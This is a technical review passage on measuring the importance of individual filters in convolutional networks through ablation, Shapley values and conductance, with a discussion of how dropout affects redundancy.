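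|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation in all convolutional layers | Similar | Smaller across the convolutional layers |
| 50% filter dropout on conv5 | 2% lower | Much smaller in conv5, larger in conv4 |

Filter dropout flattened the conv5 curve, so no class depended as heavily on one conv5 filter as before. It also greatly reduced the number of conv5 filters that matched a recognisable concept. In conv4, which had no dropout, removing a single filter did more damage than before. Zhou and colleagues interpreted this as compensation for the change in conv5. If they are right, dropout in one layer partly moves a network's dependence on single filters to the layer before it, and testing only the layer with dropout would overstate the protection.

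The smaller drops in conv5 do not show how many filters the network could lose at once. Training with half the filters missing should make losing any one of them less harmful, but a class might still depend on a particular group. The paper reports no repeated training runs for this comparison, and the dropout network was less accurate before any filters were removed.

Zhou and colleagues removed a filter by setting its weights and bias to zero. In the network with batch normalisation, this can leave a constant output if the normalisation step stays in place. They do not specify whether they kept that step, so the baseline and the normalised network may have undergone slightly different ablations. The result for the normalised network still agrees with Morcos and colleagues' finding that batch normalisation makes filters less selective.

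The 2017 network dissection study had already compared regularisers, using an AlexNet trained on an earlier, 205-class version of Places. Batch normalisation raised accuracy from about 50.0% to 50.5% but substantially reduced the number of concepts that conv5 filters matched. The researchers suggested that normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's outputs, so that concepts no longer line up with individual filters.

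That study also removed dropout from the fully connected layers. Accuracy fell to 49.2%, and conv5 developed fewer object detectors and more texture detectors. Dropout in the layers after conv5 therefore seems to encourage object detectors in conv5, whereas dropout on conv5 itself reduced the number of interpretable filters. No later study appears to have repeated the 2018 comparison by measuring class-specific damage in the same three versions of AlexNet.

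### Most and least important filters for a class

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended the class-by-class approach to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which has 512 filters. The network had learned the same 365 Places classes and classified 53.3% of validation images correctly. For each class, they set one filter at a time to zero and ranked the filters by how much this reduced the network's ability to distinguish that class from the others. They ranked the filters on training images but measured the effect of removing groups of them on validation images, which avoids the possible bias in the earlier greedy test.

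They measured how well the network told one class from all the others, using balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on images of the class and its accuracy on all other images. A network that never answers "ski resort" gets 0% of the ski resorts right and 100% of the other scenes, which averages to the chance level of 50%. Its plain accuracy would be above 99%, because only 1 in 365 images shows a ski resort.

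| Filters removed | Ski resort against all other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 filters almost eliminated the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but reduced overall accuracy by 0.7 points. Balanced accuracy makes the damage look smaller than the measure Zhou and colleagues used would. If the network's top answer determines how each image is classified, and the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. By the same calculation, it recognises about 28% after losing 4 filters and 7% after losing 20.

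The network could still identify ski resorts fairly well with only the 20 filters most important for that class, but its accuracy on all 365 classes was 2.1%, not far above chance (0.27%). The 492 removed filters, which ranked lowest for ski resorts, clearly included many that were important for other classes.

Bau and colleagues repeated the test for every class, choosing new filters each time. Removing the 20 most important filters reduced balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the 492 least important reduced it by only 3.6 points. Although leave-one-out scores can miss redundant filters, they used the ranking to find, for nearly every class, a small set of filters that the network needed to recognise that class.

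Other rankings can find such sets. *Quantitative Performance Assessment of CNN Units via Topological Entropy Calculation* (2021) ranked filters by the entropy of their outputs for a class instead of the damage from removing them. In one cumulative test, accuracy reached zero after about 38 filters were removed.

The four most important filters for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. None of these is unique to ski resorts. Bau and colleagues found that filters important to several classes matched visual concepts more closely than filters important to one class or none. A scene class seems to depend on a combination of detectors, many of them shared with other classes.

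Labels such as "snow filter" describe the images that activate a filter most strongly, and can make its role seem narrower than it is. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) examined 15 units in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, that network dissection had labelled as bus detectors. They were active on at least 98% of bus images, but also on 72% to 97% of images without a bus. Their average activation was two to six times higher for buses. This difference could still help the network recognise buses, but a unit active on most images may affect many other classes too.

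### Later evidence

Later experiments have confirmed that removing one filter can greatly reduce accuracy on a class. In *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023) removed single filters from the last convolutional layers of image classifiers. Like Zhou and colleagues, they set the filter's weights and bias to zero and looked for the class whose accuracy fell most. Removing a filter that responded to mashed avocado reduced accuracy on the ImageNet class "guacamole" by 84%.

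Removing larger groups of filters also harms some classes more than others. Meyes and colleagues removed 10% of the filters from individual layers of VGG-19 and compared five example classes. One class lost far more accuracy than the others when the filters came from either of two layers, but less than the others when they came from a third.

This kind of specialisation can develop without class labels. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained an AlexNet without labels, then added a simple classifier to predict ImageNet classes from its outputs. They used a separate set of pictures to find units that responded selectively to faces, scenes, bodies or written words, and set one group at a time to zero throughout the network.

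Removing the face-selective units reduced accuracy by an average of 53.2 points on the ten most affected classes. An answer counted as correct if the right class was among the network's top five predictions. ImageNet has no class for faces, and the affected classes included dog breeds and objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts. Removing the scene-selective units raised accuracy on the same ten classes by 2.4 points.

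Prince and colleagues chose the ten classes on one set of images and measured the losses on another, so the result does not come from picking the classes that happened to do worst. Removing random groups of the same size produced no meaningful differences between classes. For the selective groups, the classes that activated the units most strongly in the intact network tended to lose the most accuracy, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activation and change in accuracy. Each removal took out far more than a single filter, so the results show that groups of similar units specialise but do not show that any one unit is indispensable.

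*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an audio model, where removing class-specific neurons affected classification more than removing random ones. When the researchers removed 26 neurons associated with both classical music and jazz, accuracy on country and pop improved. They suggested that the model had relied too heavily on those neurons and so misclassified some country and pop recordings.

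## Shapley values for every filter of Inception-v3

A leave-one-out score can miss a filter's importance when another filter does the same job. In 2020 Ghorbani and Zou therefore measured each filter's contribution in many versions of the same network, with different sets of other filters removed. They scored all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier, with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Removing the 20 filters with the highest scores reduced the network's accuracy from 74% to 8%.

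### How filters interact

Meyes and colleagues had measured interactions directly in their small network for handwritten digits by removing units from a hidden layer of 20, both one at a time and in pairs. Removing unit 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and removing unit 19 lowered it by 11.6. The network still correctly classified more than half of the sixes in the test set when either unit was removed alone, but it misclassified those same sixes when both were removed.

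Interactions can also increase the benefit of a removal. Removing unit 5 raised accuracy on fives by 3.14 points, and removing unit 10 raised it by 0.45 points. Removing both raised it by 5.16 points, more than the 3.59-point sum of the separate gains. These are selected pairs from a small network without convolutions, so they do not show how common such interactions are. A layer of 20 units has 190 pairs, whereas Inception-v3 has about 148 million pairs of filters, and larger groups may interact too.

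Removing filters one at a time can miss the contribution of duplicates. Suppose filters A and B are duplicates, and a network's performance is 0.9 if at least one of them is active and 0.5 if neither is. Removing either one alone changes nothing because the other is still active, so both have a leave-one-out score of 0, although removing both lowers performance by 0.4.

The Shapley value is the average gain from adding a filter, over all possible orders. Whichever duplicate comes first adds 0.4, and the other adds nothing:

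| Order of adding | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.4 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

### The formula and its axioms

Let N be the set of all n filters, and let V(S) be the network's performance when only the filters in S are active and the rest are ablated. The Shapley value of filter i is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)].

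The first bracket is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the filters in S come before filter i. The second is the gain from adding i to S. For the duplicates, this gives φ_A = ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(0.9 − 0.9) = 0.2.

An equivalent form, which makes the value possible to estimate, is an average over random orders π:

φ_i = E_π[V(P_i ∪ {i}) − V(P_i)],

where P_i is the set of filters that come before i in the order π.

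Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one formula meets a short list of requirements, or axioms. For filters, they amount to the following:

- Zero contribution: a filter that never changes performance, whichever other filters are active, has a value of 0.
- Symmetry: two filters that make the same difference to every set of other filters have equal values.
- Additivity: if a performance measure is the sum of two others, a filter's value is the sum of its values on those two. Hospitals that cannot share patient data could each compute the values on their own test images and add up the results.
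- Efficiency: the values of all the filters sum to V(N) − V(∅), the performance of the full network minus that of a network with every filter ablated.

*Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists Shapley's original axioms as symmetry, additivity and "carrier", which combines zero contribution and efficiency.

The efficiency axiom's total follows from averaging over the orders in which filters are added. In any one order, each gain is measured from the performance reached at the previous step, so the gains add up to the difference between the full network's performance and the empty network's. Averaging over orders leaves this total unchanged. Ghorbani and Zou instead state that the values sum to V(N), the full network's performance, and Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) repeat this in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*. That is true only if the empty network scores zero.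 For example, the duplicates' values sum to 0.4, while V(N) is 0.9. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) gives the correct total.

The error hardly matters for Inception-v3, because its empty network would classify only about 0.1% of ImageNet images correctly. In a problem with two equally common classes, the empty network would be right half the time, so the values would account for only the accuracy above 50%.

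The proof that the formula is unique also shows how it handles interactions. It starts with simple performance functions that equal 1 if every filter in a certain group is active and 0 otherwise. Efficiency, symmetry and zero contribution leave only one way to divide that 1, which is equally among the group's members. Any performance function is a weighted sum of these simple functions and a constant, so additivity fixes every filter's value. For the duplicates,

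V = 0.5 + 0.4·[A] + 0.4·[B] − 0.4·[A and B],

where a bracket equals 1 if the filters in it are active. Filter A gets 0.4 from its own term and half of −0.4 from the shared term, which makes 0.2. The constant 0.5 belongs to neither filter.

### Estimating 17,216 values

Calculating Shapley values exactly would require measuring the network's performance with every possible set of filters, and Inception-v3 has more than 10^5,000 such sets. Vahedifar and colleagues attempted this on a small image benchmark and had completed 30% of the calculation after a week on four graphics processors. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimated the values, using random orders of the filters and two ways of avoiding unnecessary tests.

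In each round, they shuffled the filters into a random order and measured the intact network's accuracy on 128 random images. They then ablated the filters one at a time in that order, fixing each at its mean output, and measured accuracy after each removal. Each fall in accuracy is one sample of the removed filter's contribution to the filters that remain. Removing filters in random order is equivalent to adding them in random order, so the average of a filter's samples approaches its Shapley value.

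The estimate needs many rounds because the values are tiny. Dividing 74 percentage points of accuracy among 17,216 filters gives an average value of about 0.004 points. One image in a batch of 128 accounts for 0.78 points, so removing an average filter changes the net number of correctly classified images by one only about once in 180 removals.

Early truncation ends each round once accuracy falls below a threshold and records a contribution of zero for every filter not yet removed. Removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random was enough to reach that point, so truncation avoids roughly 90% of the tests. Ghorbani and Zou give the threshold as 20% accuracy in one appendix and 10% in another. The accuracy remaining at the cut-off is not credited to any filter, so with a threshold of 20% the estimates sum to roughly 54 percentage points instead of 74.

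Bandit sampling concentrates the remaining tests on filters whose rank is still in doubt. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best-paying slot machines in as few plays as possible. The aim here was to find the 100 filters with the highest values. For each filter, the algorithm keeps the average of its t samples, their variance s² and a confidence interval that extends on either side of the average by

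√(2 ln(2/δ) s² / t) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1)),

where δ is the accepted probability of error, set at 0.1. If the 100th-highest estimate lies outside a filter's interval, the filter is clearly in or out of the top 100, and the algorithm stops sampling it. If the estimate lies inside, sampling continues. A tolerance of 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points, prevents endless sampling of near-ties.

Ghorbani and Zou checked the bandit step on SqueezeNet, which has 2,976 filters. The bandit step needed 8.7% as many samples as plain random sampling, and the values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988. They estimated that truncation made the calculation about ten times faster again.

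Scoring Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou report about 45 million forward passes, each on a batch of 128 images, but the 3,000 rounds they describe mostly ended before 1,500 removals, which makes at most about 4.5 million passes. The 3,000 rounds are also too few for the stopping rule. With the published settings, the confidence interval of the filter ranked 100th cannot shrink to the tolerance before about 70,000 samples. The run presumably stopped earlier than the rule required, so it is less certain exactly which filters belong in the top 100. This does not undermine the removal test, which measured the damage directly on 25,000 images not used in the scoring.

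### Removing the highest-ranked filters

| Filters removed from Inception-v3 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 10 with the highest Shapley values | 38% |
| 20 with the highest Shapley values | 8% |
| 30 with the highest Shapley values | about chance |
| 20 at random | no change |
| About 10% of all filters, at random | network no longer works |

Twenty filters are 0.12% of the network's total. A random set of 20 will almost never contain any of the top 20, so the lack of damage from random removal provides little evidence about those filters. It does show that most of the others are individually dispensable.

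Inception-v3 can fail after losing either a few important filters or a great many with low Shapley values. Randomly removing 10% of the network takes out about 1,700 filters, but on average only two of the top 20 and three of the top 30. Losing those few would probably leave much of the accuracy intact, so most of the collapse must come from the combined loss of filters with low values.

Inception-v3 collapses after losing 10% of its filters at random, whereas a single layer of VGG-16 could lose most of its filters without harm. The VGG-16 experiments removed the filters with the smallest weights from one layer at a time. Random removal from every layer of Inception-v3 also removes important filters, and each layer receives the altered output of the damaged layers before it.

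The 100 highest-ranked filters were more common in the early layers. Ghorbani and Zou link this to the general features that early layers detect, which can help identify any class. The early filters they examined responded to white or black areas and to vertical stripes, while important filters in later layers responded to colourful or crowded images.

The position of the top filters complicates the comparison with random removal. Early layers of Inception-v3 are narrow, with 32 filters in the first, so losing a few filters there removes a large part of the input to the rest of the network. Most randomly chosen filters come from wider, later layers. The published comparison does not separate the effect of removing particular filters from the effect of their position. Comparing the top filters with random ones from the same layers would show how much each contributes to the damage.

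### Filters for a single class

Ghorbani and Zou also ran the algorithm using accuracy on a single class as the performance measure. They excluded the 20% of filters (about 3,400) that contributed most to overall accuracy, then ranked the rest. For each of the four classes they report (carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells), removing the top 40 filters drastically reduced the network's ability to recognise the class but left overall accuracy intact. The small effect on other classes is partly a result of excluding the filters that mattered most overall.

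These filters tended to be in later layers, unlike those most important to overall accuracy. One filter for zebras responded to diagonal stripes. One filter for dumbbells responded to dumbbell shapes, and another responded to people with visible arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells. The network may therefore recognise some dumbbells partly from the person lifting them.

For the same four classes, Ghorbani and Zou compared Shapley values with three simpler rankings: the size of a filter's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), the size of its output measured in the same way, and its leave-one-out score. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values damaged recognition of the class more than removing those ranked highest by the other measures. This would be expected if some filters partly duplicate others, because leave-one-out scores underrate such filters.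 But the tests used only 25 images per class to compute the values and another 25 to measure the damage, so each test image counts for 4 percentage points. Four classes are also too few to show how large the advantage would be across all 1,000.

Weight size may be a better guide in some networks than in others. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) compared weight size with Shapley values in small fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. Without a penalty on the weights, networks with up to 50 hidden units showed almost no correlation between a unit's average absolute weight and its Shapley value. With an L1 penalty, the correlation was high at every size tested.

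### Comparison with conductance

The main rival in the 2020 experiments was conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, derived from a method for explaining individual predictions. That method, integrated gradients, changes an image gradually from a baseline, such as a black picture, into the real photograph. Along the way it adds up how strongly each pixel affects the network's score for a class. Conductance counts only the part of the effect that passes through a particular unit. For a unit with output y, it is

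Cond(y) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂x_i) dα,

where F is the score, x the photograph, x′ the baseline and i a pixel. The derivatives apply to the intermediate image x′ + α(x − x′). Summing over all positions in a feature map gives the conductance of the filter.

The gradual change matters because a unit can be important even when small changes to its output have no effect. Suppose a unit doubles its input and the next step caps the result at 1. When the input is 1, the result is already at the cap, so the gradient is zero. But as the input increases from 0 to 1, the result also rises from 0 to 1, and conductance attributes that whole rise to the unit.

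The conductances in each layer add up to the same total, F(x) − F(x′), so filters in narrow layers have higher conductances on average than filters in wide ones. Shapley values instead divide a single total among the filters of all layers.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 ImageNet photographs, using a GoogLeNet with 5,484 filters. For each photograph, they scored the filters and set those with the highest conductance to zero. Removing an average of 3.7 filters was enough to change the network's answer, and only three photographs needed more than ten. Among each photograph's top filters, conductance correlated at 0.79 with the fall in the class score when they removed each filter alone. Activation correlated at only 0.07, which suggests that a strong response is a poor sign of importance.

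Ghorbani and Zou averaged conductance over 100 images to obtain one ranking of Inception-v3's filters, then compared it with the Shapley ranking on several tasks:

| Test | Shapley value | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to bring accuracy down to chance | 30 | about 60 |
| Accuracy on carousels without the top 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
| Accuracy on carousels without the top 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
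| Filters removed to block an attack | 16 | 20 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after blocking the attack | 67% | 53.2% |
| Accuracy of a face classifier after repair (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |

The attack made changes to each image that were too small for a person to notice but caused the network to give a randomly chosen wrong answer. To find the filters responsible, Ghorbani and Zou used the attack's success rate minus accuracy on ordinary images as the performance measure. Removing the 16 filters with the highest Shapley values cut the success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%. An attacker who knows which filters are missing can design new changes for the damaged network, so removing them is not a general defence. Attacks designed on other networks became 37% less successful on average.

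The face classifier was a SqueezeNet trained to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities. It correctly classified only 54.7% of the Black women in a test set balanced by race and gender. Some filters had negative Shapley values on this test set, meaning that the network did better without them on average. Removing the most harmful ones raised accuracy on Black women to 81.9%. Choosing filters by conductance meant removing 105, many more than with Shapley values, and gave a smaller improvement.

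Shapley values did better in all of these tests, but they had an advantage because Ghorbani and Zou computed them with the same performance measure and kind of ablation used to judge the rankings. Conductance explains the score for a single image, and an average over 100 images may not reflect accuracy on 25,000. The comparison shows that matching filter scores to the task helps, but not how much of the gain comes from averaging over sets of filters.

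A greedy search like the one Zhou and colleagues ran on one layer of AlexNet, which tests all the remaining filters again after each removal, would have been a stronger baseline. Choosing 20 filters this way from all of Inception-v3 would take about 344,000 tests. That is fewer than the Shapley calculation used, although each test would need more than 128 images to detect small differences.

Ghorbani and Zou took 19 hours to compute conductance and 21 to compute Shapley values on the same machines. The times are this close only with the original way of computing conductance. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, had already proved that conductance equals integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer itself, which standard software can calculate for many units at once. With 50 steps between the baseline and each of 100 images,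 this method needs about 5,000 forward and backward passes, compared with the 46 million gradient calculations that Ghorbani and Zou report. Conductance therefore takes far less computation than Shapley values. It is still in use, and *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies the same formula to models that rank search results.

### Objections to Shapley values as importance scores

A filter's Shapley value depends on the ablation rule as well as on the network. V(S) is the network's performance when the output of every filter outside S is fixed at a chosen value, and changing that value changes V for almost every set. Ghorbani and Zou used the mean, while Dixit and colleagues used zero. Either rule can cause errors in later layers, as the first section showed. These errors can accumulate when hundreds of filters are ablated at once, and the algorithm attributes them to whichever filters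 it removed. Calculating the values under both rules would show how much the ranking changes, but no published study appears to have done this for the filters of a large convolutional network.

The formula may also give too much weight to badly damaged networks. Its average counts every possible number of active filters equally, from none to all but one. For Inception-v3, about 90% of those numbers leave a network that no longer works, and it is not obvious why a filter's contribution to a broken network should affect its importance. These contributions have little effect in practice, because a network that performs at chance has almost no accuracy left to lose. Truncation sets them to exactly zero, so the published ranking reflects networks that have lost up to about a tenth of their filters. A filter that would revive a broken network could still be ranked too low, but it would be of little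 interest to someone studying the intact network.

Similar objections apply to using Shapley values to rate a model's inputs instead of its filters. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the mathematical properties of the value may not match what people expect from an explanation. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that some sets of inputs should not count, and that including them can give an irrelevant input a non-zero value or a relevant one a value of zero. Filters avoid part of the difficulty because an experimenter can actually switch them off and measure the network that remains. Whether an average over so many damaged networks is useful still depends on what the score is for.

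Shapley values take interactions between filters into account, but the averaging can hide those interactions when the values are used to predict damage. Suppose two filters are useful only together, so performance is 0.9 if both are active and 0.5 otherwise. Each has a Shapley value of 0.2, the same as each of the duplicates. Yet removing one filter from this pair lowers performance by 0.4, while removing one duplicate has no effect. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual values cannot reveal this dependence and suggest analysing pairs of units as well.

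Duplicate filters can also make the ranking miss a damaging set. If ten identical filters together contribute 0.4 to performance, each has a value of 0.04 and ranks below a single filter with a value of 0.05. Removing filters from the top of the ranking would start with that single filter, although losing all ten duplicates would do eight times as much damage. The axioms guarantee only a consistent division of the total performance, not that the top-ranked filters are the smallest damaging set, so fewer than 30 filters might be enough to destroy Inception-v3.

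The practical objection to Shapley values is still the amount of computation they require. Ghorbani and Zou needed 2,100 machine-hours for one network and one performance measure, and each new measure needs a new calculation. A score that takes less computation may be good enough for shrinking a network, though several studies have used Shapley values for pruning. The computation is easier to justify when the aim is to find a few filters responsible for a specific fault, such as the face classifier's errors on Black women.

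### Later estimators and tests

No later study appears to have repeated the removals on Inception-v3, so the figures of 38% and 8% come from one trained network. In the closest newer test, Dixit and colleagues calculated Shapley values for the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model. An expert is a block of the network that processes only some of the words, and each of the model's 32 layers has eight. The researchers ranked the experts by their contribution to simple arithmetic, then removed some and tested the model on school mathematics problems. The intact model solved about 65% of these problems.

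Without the 40 highest-ranked experts, Mixtral solved none of the problems. Removing a single highly ranked expert did about as much damage as removing the 70 lowest-ranked. Importance is as unevenly spread across Mixtral's experts as across Inception-v3's filters, but 40 experts are 16% of the total, and each contains far more weights than a filter. The ranking took just under nine days on one graphics processor, using 1,000 random orders without bandit sampling.

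Some newer estimators still aim to find only the highest Shapley values, but try to do so with less computation. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) treats this as a separate problem and describes bandit methods that choose the next sample based on how uncertain a player's place in the top k is and how many samples that player already has.

Other methods avoid repeated removal. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) looks for faulty neurons with Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values in a single backward pass. Deep SHAP replaces non-linear steps, such as ReLUs, with linear approximations around a reference activation. This is much faster than sampling, but it does not measure the accuracy of any network with filters missing. A Deep SHAP ranking would therefore need its own removal test before anyone could compare it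 with the Inception-v3 results.

Vahedifar and colleagues applied the original combination of random orders, truncation and bandit sampling to the filters of ResNet-18, to help the network learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. After each task, they froze the weights of the filters with the highest Shapley values. On CIFAR-100 divided into ten tasks, the network reached an average accuracy of 79.8% when told which task each image belonged to, compared with 64.0% for Winning SubNetworks, an earlier method that also freezes part of the network. Vahedifar and colleagues credit the difference to the Shapley ranking, but Winning SubNetworks also differs in selecting individual weights instead of whole filters.

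## The same network trained with and without filter dropout

Removing 30 of Inception-v3's 17,216 filters destroys its accuracy, but like most convolutional networks of its time, it had no dropout in its convolutional layers. Dropping filters at random during training might stop a network from depending so heavily on a few of them. Ghorbani and Zou tested this in an appendix to their 2020 paper by training SqueezeNet with and without filter dropout. Dropout made the network harder to damage, but removing its 30 highest-ranked filters still ruined its accuracy.

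### Two face classifiers

Both networks have 2,976 filters and classify celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset as male or female. The network without filter dropout, which Ghorbani and Zou also used in their repair experiment, classifies 98.0% of test images correctly. The other, trained with a dropout rate of 0.5, reaches 95.0%. For each network, Ghorbani and Zou estimated every filter's Shapley value and then removed filters in order of value, fixing their outputs at the mean.

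The dropout network's Shapley values were closer to zero. Its accuracy fell more slowly when Ghorbani and Zou removed the highest-valued filters first, although losing the top 30 (1% of the total) still made it useless. When they removed the lowest-valued filters first, it withstood the loss of nearly 1,500, almost half the total. By comparison, removing about a fifth of the filters at random broke the SqueezeNet trained without dropout. The curves also fall sharply from 60% to 40% because the two classes differ in size.

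Ghorbani and Zou suggest that dropout encourages redundancy but still leaves a small number of critical filters.

### Do values near zero mean redundancy?

Each network's Shapley values must add up to its intact accuracy minus its accuracy with every filter ablated, so smaller values don't necessarily mean that the filters matter less. With every filter ablated, the network gives the same answer for every input, and its accuracy is either 60% or 40% depending on which answer it gives.

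| | Without dropout | With filter dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Intact accuracy | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Total to divide, if the constant answer is right 60% of the time | 38 points | 35 points |
| Average per filter | 0.0128 points | 0.0118 points |
| Total to divide, if it is right 40% of the time | 58 points | 55 points |
| Average per filter | 0.0195 points | 0.0185 points |

For SqueezeNet, Ghorbani and Zou stopped each round of removals once accuracy fell below 60%, so their estimates should sum to about 38 and 35 points even if the two ablated networks gave different answers. The average filter value is therefore nearly the same in both networks, and dropout can only have changed how the values spread around that average. Either the most valuable filters became less valuable and the others more valuable, or large positive and large negative values both shrank.

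A narrower spread does not prove redundancy. Suppose two networks each have four filters and 36 points of accuracy to divide among them. In the first, each filter adds 9 points regardless of the others. In the second, any one filter is enough for full accuracy. By symmetry, every filter in both networks has a Shapley value of 9, but removing filters has very different effects:

| Filters removed | Points lost, separate contributions | Points lost, redundant filters |
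|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 0 |
| 4 | 36 | 36 |

The evidence for redundancy in SqueezeNet is therefore the removal test, in which the dropout network survived without nearly half its filters.

A reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper pointed out that even a neuron with a Shapley value of exactly zero might still have a significant role. Suppose a network's accuracy is 70% with no filters, 50% with only filter A, 70% with only filter B and 90% with both. Adding A first lowers accuracy by 20 points and adding it second raises accuracy by 20, so A's Shapley value is zero. Removing A from the intact network would still lower accuracy from 90% to 70%.

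### Average and targeted removal

If dropout applies to every layer, a rate of 0.5 removes about 1,488 of SqueezeNet's filters at a time. A network trained this way still fails after losing 30 because random removal almost never takes out all the members of a particular small group.

A random mask removes, on average, 15 of any given 30 filters. About one mask in 6,200 removes 25 or more, and about one in a billion (2⁻³⁰) removes all 30. Even with 100 million masks, there is only a 9% chance that at least one removes the whole group.

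Training with dropout minimises the average loss over these masks, weighted by each mask's probability. Even if removing the 30 critical filters raised the loss to 1,000 times its usual value, the masks that remove all of them would raise the average by only about one part in a million. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the network to work without those particular filters.

Morcos and colleagues' argument about copied information leads to the same conclusion. At a dropout rate of 0.5, a network needs seven copies of a piece of information to keep the chance of losing them all below 1%. Removing 30 random filters from SqueezeNet would have about a one in 200 trillion chance of deleting all seven. An experimenter who knew where the copies were could delete them by removing seven filters, and could eliminate four such pieces of information by removing 28. Real filters are unlikely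 to hold exact copies, but the same reasoning applies to any small group of filters that can substitute for one another.

SqueezeNet's architecture also limits what dropout can achieve. The standard version with 2,976 filters passes every image through eight narrow layers, two of which have only 16 filters each, and no shortcut leads around them. If all 16 outputs of one of these layers are set to constants, every later layer receives the same input for every image, and the network can no longer tell images apart. Removing those 16 filters therefore destroys the network, however it was trained. Ghorbani and Zou do not report which layers the top 30 filters came from, so these bottlenecks may partly explain the collapse. A wider architecture might have withstood more removals.

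### Strength of the SqueezeNet comparison

The comparison uses one network for each condition and has no error bars. Two SqueezeNets trained the same way from different random weights would also produce somewhat different curves, and the experiment does not measure how different. It tests only one dropout rate, so it cannot show whether more dropout gives more protection.

The dropout network starts 3 points lower, so it has slightly less accuracy to lose, but this difference is too small to explain why it tolerates losing almost half its filters. Still, the networks differ in how well they learned the task as well as in how they respond to damage, so a fairer test would compare networks of equal accuracy, perhaps by using a lower dropout rate.

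The slower decline under highest-first removal could also come from errors in ranking the dropout network's filters. When Shapley values are close together, sampling errors are more likely to put filters in the wrong order. Highest-first removal would then miss some of the most important filters, and the curve would look gentler. In a check on SqueezeNet, the bandit estimates explained 97.5% of the variance in values from plain random sampling, but Ghorbani and Zou report no separate check for the dropout network. Under lowest-first removal, ranking errors would make the decline steeper, because useful filters would be removed too early. The dropout network's survival after losing nearly half its filters in that order is therefore stronger evidence that dropout creates spare capacity.

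Mean ablation probably makes the comparison more cautious. Zero ablation would have favoured the dropout network, which had trained with some filters set to zero, whereas neither network had trained with filters fixed at their means. The dropout network might have withstood more removals under zero ablation, but the result would have been harder to attribute to redundancy.

It is also surprising that the dropout network did not keep working after losing more than half its filters. If it can work without a random half, it should be able to lose more when the least useful are removed first. One possible reason is that dropout removes about half of each layer, while ranking filters across the whole network may remove them mostly from a few layers. The network may also have performed poorly with half its filters missing during training, in which case it could never tolerate losing a random 50%.

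*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* supports part of the SqueezeNet result. In its AlexNet experiment, filter dropout also reduced the network's dependence on single filters, but only in the layer where it was applied. No later study appears to have repeated the SqueezeNet comparison. Several have tested other forms of dropout, and their results depend heavily on what the dropout removed during training.

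### Dropping regions and whole feature maps

Ordinary dropout in a convolutional layer switches off individual values in the feature maps. Neighbouring values carry similar information, so the next layer can often recover what is missing. Filter dropout, which Tompson and colleagues introduced as SpatialDropout in 2015, avoids this by dropping whole maps. *DropBlock* (Ghiasi, Lin and Le, 2018) proposed dropping square regions instead.

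Ghiasi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with and without several forms of dropout, averaging accuracy over three runs. Accuracy was 76.51% without dropout, 76.80% with ordinary dropout, 77.41% with SpatialDropout and 78.13% with DropBlock. For ordinary dropout and SpatialDropout, they tried several rates and reported the best, which for SpatialDropout was 0.1. Filter dropout therefore does not always reduce accuracy, and the 3-point loss in SqueezeNet may be due to its much higher dropout rate.

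The best DropBlock setting used blocks of 7 × 7 values in the last two groups of layers. At the image size used, the maps in ResNet-50's last group are also 7 × 7, so each block covers a whole map and DropBlock is filter dropout there. In the group before, each block covers about a quarter of a map.

Ghiasi and colleagues then dropped values at test time. The network trained without dropout quickly lost accuracy. Networks trained with ordinary dropout and with 7 × 7 blocks both tolerated the loss of individual values. When 7 × 7 blocks were dropped, the network trained with ordinary dropout lost accuracy faster than the one trained with blocks. These blocks cover whole maps in the last group, so this is also evidence that filter dropout protects an ImageNet network against random filter removal. The experiment did not remove the highest-ranked filters.

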